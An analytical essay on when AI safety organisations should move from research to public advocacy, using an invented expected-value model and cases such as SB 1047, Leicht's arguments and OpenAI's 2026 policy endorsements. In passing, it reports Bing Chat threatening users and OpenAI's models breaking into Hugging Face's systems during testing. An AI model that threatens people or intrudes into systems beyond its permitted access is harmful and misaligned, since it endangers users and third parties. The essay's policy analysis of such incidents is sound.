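Berger came to think AI was a more important problem, but he attributed this to technical progress, not public attention. In his analysis, evidence changes the estimated size of the problem, while attention changes the chance of doing something about it. This distinction is sensible, since press coverage does not make a risk larger. However, he published the analysis after the foundation had made its decision, when any organisation would want to present its reasons as orderly.

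### A small model of the choice

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the two can interact. Let p be the chance that the danger is near, q the chance that a campaign changes policy, B the benefit if the danger is near and the policy changes, and C the cost of the campaign. The campaign is then worth

p × q × B − C.

Suppose B is 1,000 and C is 2. Research has the same benefit and cost, but its chance of success is 0.03 whether or not the public is interested.

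| Situation | p | q | Value of campaign | Value of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.01 | −1 | 1 |
| New technical evidence only | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 4 |
| New public attention only | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8 | 4 |

An organisation that followed this calculation would begin with research. When a technical result doubled p, research would become four times as valuable while a campaign would only break even, so the organisation would do more research and avoid publicity. Once the public took an interest, the campaign would be worth twice as much as the research. The organisation's research would change first and its advocacy years later, much as happened in the field between 2016 and 2023, even though it had taken the evidence seriously throughout.

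Evidence and attention also make each other more valuable, because the formula multiplies them. Doubling p adds 1 to the value of a campaign when hardly anyone is listening and 5 when many people are.

But doubling p cannot make the campaign better than research. With equal costs and benefits, the campaign is better only if q is above 0.03. Technical evidence could still make the campaign the better choice by making research look less likely to succeed. This happened at MIRI, which lost hope in alignment before it turned to the public.

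These numbers were bound to fit the historical pattern, so the fit does not show that organisations reasoned this way. If q had really been 0.04 in 2020, a campaign would already have been worth more than research, and the field would have been wrong not to campaign. Nobody knows the true value of q, partly because few people tried campaigning.

It is also easy to overestimate q, which should measure only the difference one campaign makes. If a law has a 30 percent chance of passing without a group's help and a 31 percent chance with it, the group's q is 0.01, however excited the public is. Public attention attracts other campaigners, so a newcomer may have little to add.

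A 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, because advocacy is far from crowded. It estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Its author runs a think tank that does advocacy and warns readers to discount the argument accordingly. The ratio shows that advocates are scarcer than researchers, but not that an additional advocate would achieve more than an additional researcher.

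### When attention fades

Public interest may disappear before an organisation can use it. If q rises for only one year and a group needs eighteen months to hire a policy team, the group pays for a full campaign with no better chance of success than before. Open Philanthropy faced a version of this problem when it was short of staff after ChatGPT's release.

A short period of attention can still be worth using if it leaves behind a law or an institution, as it did with the safety institutes. Letting it pass can also make problems harder to fix later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Morris worm. In 1988 a graduate student wrote a program to count the machines on the internet, but it spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had long known about the underlying weaknesses,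 and the press covered the incident heavily. The government prosecuted the student, but nobody made structural reforms, and the flaws became much harder to remove once businesses depended on the network.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely." The example supports this conclusion only if officials in 1988 could have made the internet secure without stifling it, which is hard to know.

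### When the public worries about something else

The public can pay attention to AI without paying attention to catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and those about existential risk least. In 2026 much public anger was about data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them, often over water and electricity bills. Opponents blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of the year.

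The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, ranging from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centres. An advocate who saw these bills might estimate q at 0.05 when q for her own proposal was still 0.01.

Anton Leicht, who doubted that a mass movement would help AI safety, thinks attention can also make policy worse. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once an aspect of AI becomes a leading political issue, what happens to it depends more on prices, unemployment and the public mood than on the merits of any proposal. His example is the interest Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took in AI safety, which he regards as an extension of their campaign against corporate power. He thinks the bill they proposed was badly designed and had almost no chance of passing.

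Advocates can respond to public attention by working out the best version of policies politicians already want. On child safety, Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, prefers testing whether chatbots deceive or flatter users over simple age checks, because the same faults could matter in far more capable systems. This approach works where a popular worry and a severe risk share a cause. It seems less useful for securing international inspection of training runs, because no popular worry obviously leads to that policy.

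### Leicht's case against moving early

Leicht's best-known argument is that advocates did lasting damage by using the attention of 2023 to push for binding rules. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill's opponents included academics and smaller technology companies, and Leicht (2024) observed in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that they had mostly kept fighting even after its supporters made concessions. He expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another and knew which arguments worked.

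He gave two reasons why early regulation is especially likely to provoke such opposition. People feel its burdens immediately but never see the future harms it prevents. Early warnings can also sound false before they come true. Some advocates who had emphasised that AI might help people create pathogens lost credibility when studies found that the models of the time added little to the risk.

In the model, an early campaign can reduce q later. Suppose a group campaigns at the start, when campaigning is worth −1, and the resulting opposition cuts q in the later period of attention from 0.05 to 0.03. The later campaign is then worth 4 instead of 8, so campaigning early reduces the total value by 5. Leicht would have preferred advocates to spend the first period building up the safety institutes, which had met little resistance and could give officials credible advice once the danger was clearer.

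Events since then have gone better for the advocates than he expected. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the year after the veto, and New York passed a weakened version of its own bill, the RAISE Act. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, attributes that result to popular opposition that senators believed was genuine, and fears that an organised movement would make such opposition look manufactured. Still, the vote shows that opponents of regulation could lose badly less than a year after the fight over SB 1047. The narrower state laws may show that the first attempt prepared the way for a second, or that it forced advocates to settle for less.

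The disagreement depends partly on whether opponents would have organised anyway. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have resisted the first serious proposal whenever it came, in which case waiting would only have delayed their opposition. The disagreement also depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or suddenly. Leicht expected harms to grow fairly smoothly, so that smaller accidents would create better opportunities later. He conceded that his case is weaker if danger comes in sudden jumps, because the first opportunity might be the only one.

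### The debate over waiting for evidence

The veto of SB 1047 also added to a debate over how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. Newsom said that California's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted to leave existing rules alone until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers took a milder position in a 2024 article, arguing that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that require a heavy commitment.

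Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

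Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules from process rules. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, commission outside risk assessments or report serious incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce information and usually cost much less than substantive rules.

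They listed 15 such measures and checked which ones seven jurisdictions had in February 2025. The EU had nine fully in place. Britain and the United States each had one fully in place, a government institute to study AI. The attention of 2023 had led both countries to set up a body to examine the evidence, but it had produced few legal duties for companies to supply that evidence.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show that waiting is wrong for AI. Studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer when the tobacco industry called for more research, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI causing a catastrophe.

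The model needs one more term to represent the case for waiting. Let D be the harm that a successful campaign does if the danger is not near, for example by holding back useful products. The campaign is then worth

q × [p × B − (1 − p) × D] − C.

Suppose D is 100. With p at 0.10 and q at 0.05, the campaign's value falls from 3 to −1.5. With p at 0.20, it is worth 4. If p is only 0.05, the expression in brackets is negative, and every increase in q makes the campaign more harmful. Public attention therefore increases the harm from a mistaken policy as well as the benefit from a good one. Process rules reduce D, so an advocate who is unsure of p can support them with less risk of doing harm.

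The two sides moved closer during 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was a lead writer of the California report, which Newsom requested after his veto. The report accepts forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, on the grounds that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. It mainly recommends process rules, such as those for publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers and reporting harmful incidents. SB 53 later took much the same approach.

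Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of severe risks had grown in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The warnings about pathogens that had embarrassed some advocates now looked more premature than mistaken.

Although the evidence has improved, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

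### Telling opportunity from conformity

An organisation that was silent in 2021 and outspoken in 2023 may have noticed that speaking out had become more likely to work, or it may have been saying what had become fashionable. Its public statements would look much the same either way, but other evidence could help distinguish the two explanations.

| Observation | If it seized an opportunity | If it conformed to fashion |
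|---|---|---|
| Documents from before the surge | Drafts or plans that say when to act | Reasons appear only afterwards |
| Work that changes | Mainly work that needs an audience | Whatever others are changing |
| Response to a crowded field | Looks for gaps | Joins the most popular activity |
| After interest falls | Campaigns less, with research and private forecasts unchanged | Gives the whole subject less priority |

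Open Philanthropy does fairly well on these tests. It kept a high standard for grants when AI became popular, and its largest funding increases came after many governments had lost interest. MIRI is harder to classify. It kept campaigning when officials became less receptive, which an organisation following fashion would not have done, but one interested only in opportunity should have considered cutting back.

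OpenAI is a harder and more recent case. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills on subjects including AI auditors and biological threats. OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. This explanation is plausible, since OpenAI knew more about its new model than outsiders did.

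But all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so supporting them was an easy way to go along with the prevailing mood. Lehane also wanted companies to notify anyone whose systems a model broke into during development or testing. Such a break-in closely matches what OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face in July, so the incident probably influenced the request. Spending money and political effort on the same rules when fewer people are watching would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's commitment.

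Following other people's views can be reasonable when they know something relevant. In 2016, Karnofsky treated experts' reactions to *Superintelligence* as evidence. A thousand signatures from researchers who had each examined the question would also deserve weight, but if most of them signed because respected colleagues had, they would add little information to the first few signatures.

### What to do in quiet periods

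If attention creates opportunities, organisations should spend quiet periods preparing for them. Suppose there is an even chance that the public will become interested, and that q would then be 0.05 for a prepared group and 0.01 for an unprepared one. If p is 0.10 and B is 1,000, then ignoring D, preparation is worth 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.04 × 1,000 = 2, as much as a campaign costs. Berger wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees were "well-prepared" for the 2023 debate because they had worked on AI for years, and he thought policymakers would otherwise have acted more slowly. He was judging his own foundation's grants, but the safety institutes did need people who already knew how to test models.

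Preparing for public attention can take fairly few resources. Leicht recommends developing proposals that politicians could adopt and circulating them before the subject becomes prominent. In January 2026 he predicted a brief opportunity in Congress, from after that November's elections until the presidential primaries approached in late 2027. He warned against simply waiting for a disaster to change politics, noting in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that one may never come, or that the first may be catastrophic.

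He would also use quiet periods to settle some questions before the public takes them up. Frontier safety rules and international treaties need precise wording, which he thinks negotiators can achieve more easily with less public attention. He worries that delaying the public's say is undemocratic, but answers that elected officials may try to find a solution first and let voters judge it afterwards. That answer is weaker if the affected companies take part in the negotiations without the public.

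The conformity account implies nearly the opposite about speaking out. A campaign in a quiet period is mostly wasted if q is low because people have considered the issue and do not care. But if q is low because everyone is waiting for someone else to speak, one more voice could make the most difference during a quiet period. A small public appeal or an anonymous survey can help an organisation find out which is true, and costs far less than a full campaign.

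An organisation that suspects it is following fashion can also write down its forecasts and decide in advance which technical results would make it change strategy. Otherwise it may gather evidence for years without acting on it. Open Philanthropy considered working on lead poisoning in 2019 and received a report on it in 2021, but took another two and a half years to start in earnest. Berger wrote that each delay had seemed reasonable at the time, but that together they were a mistake.
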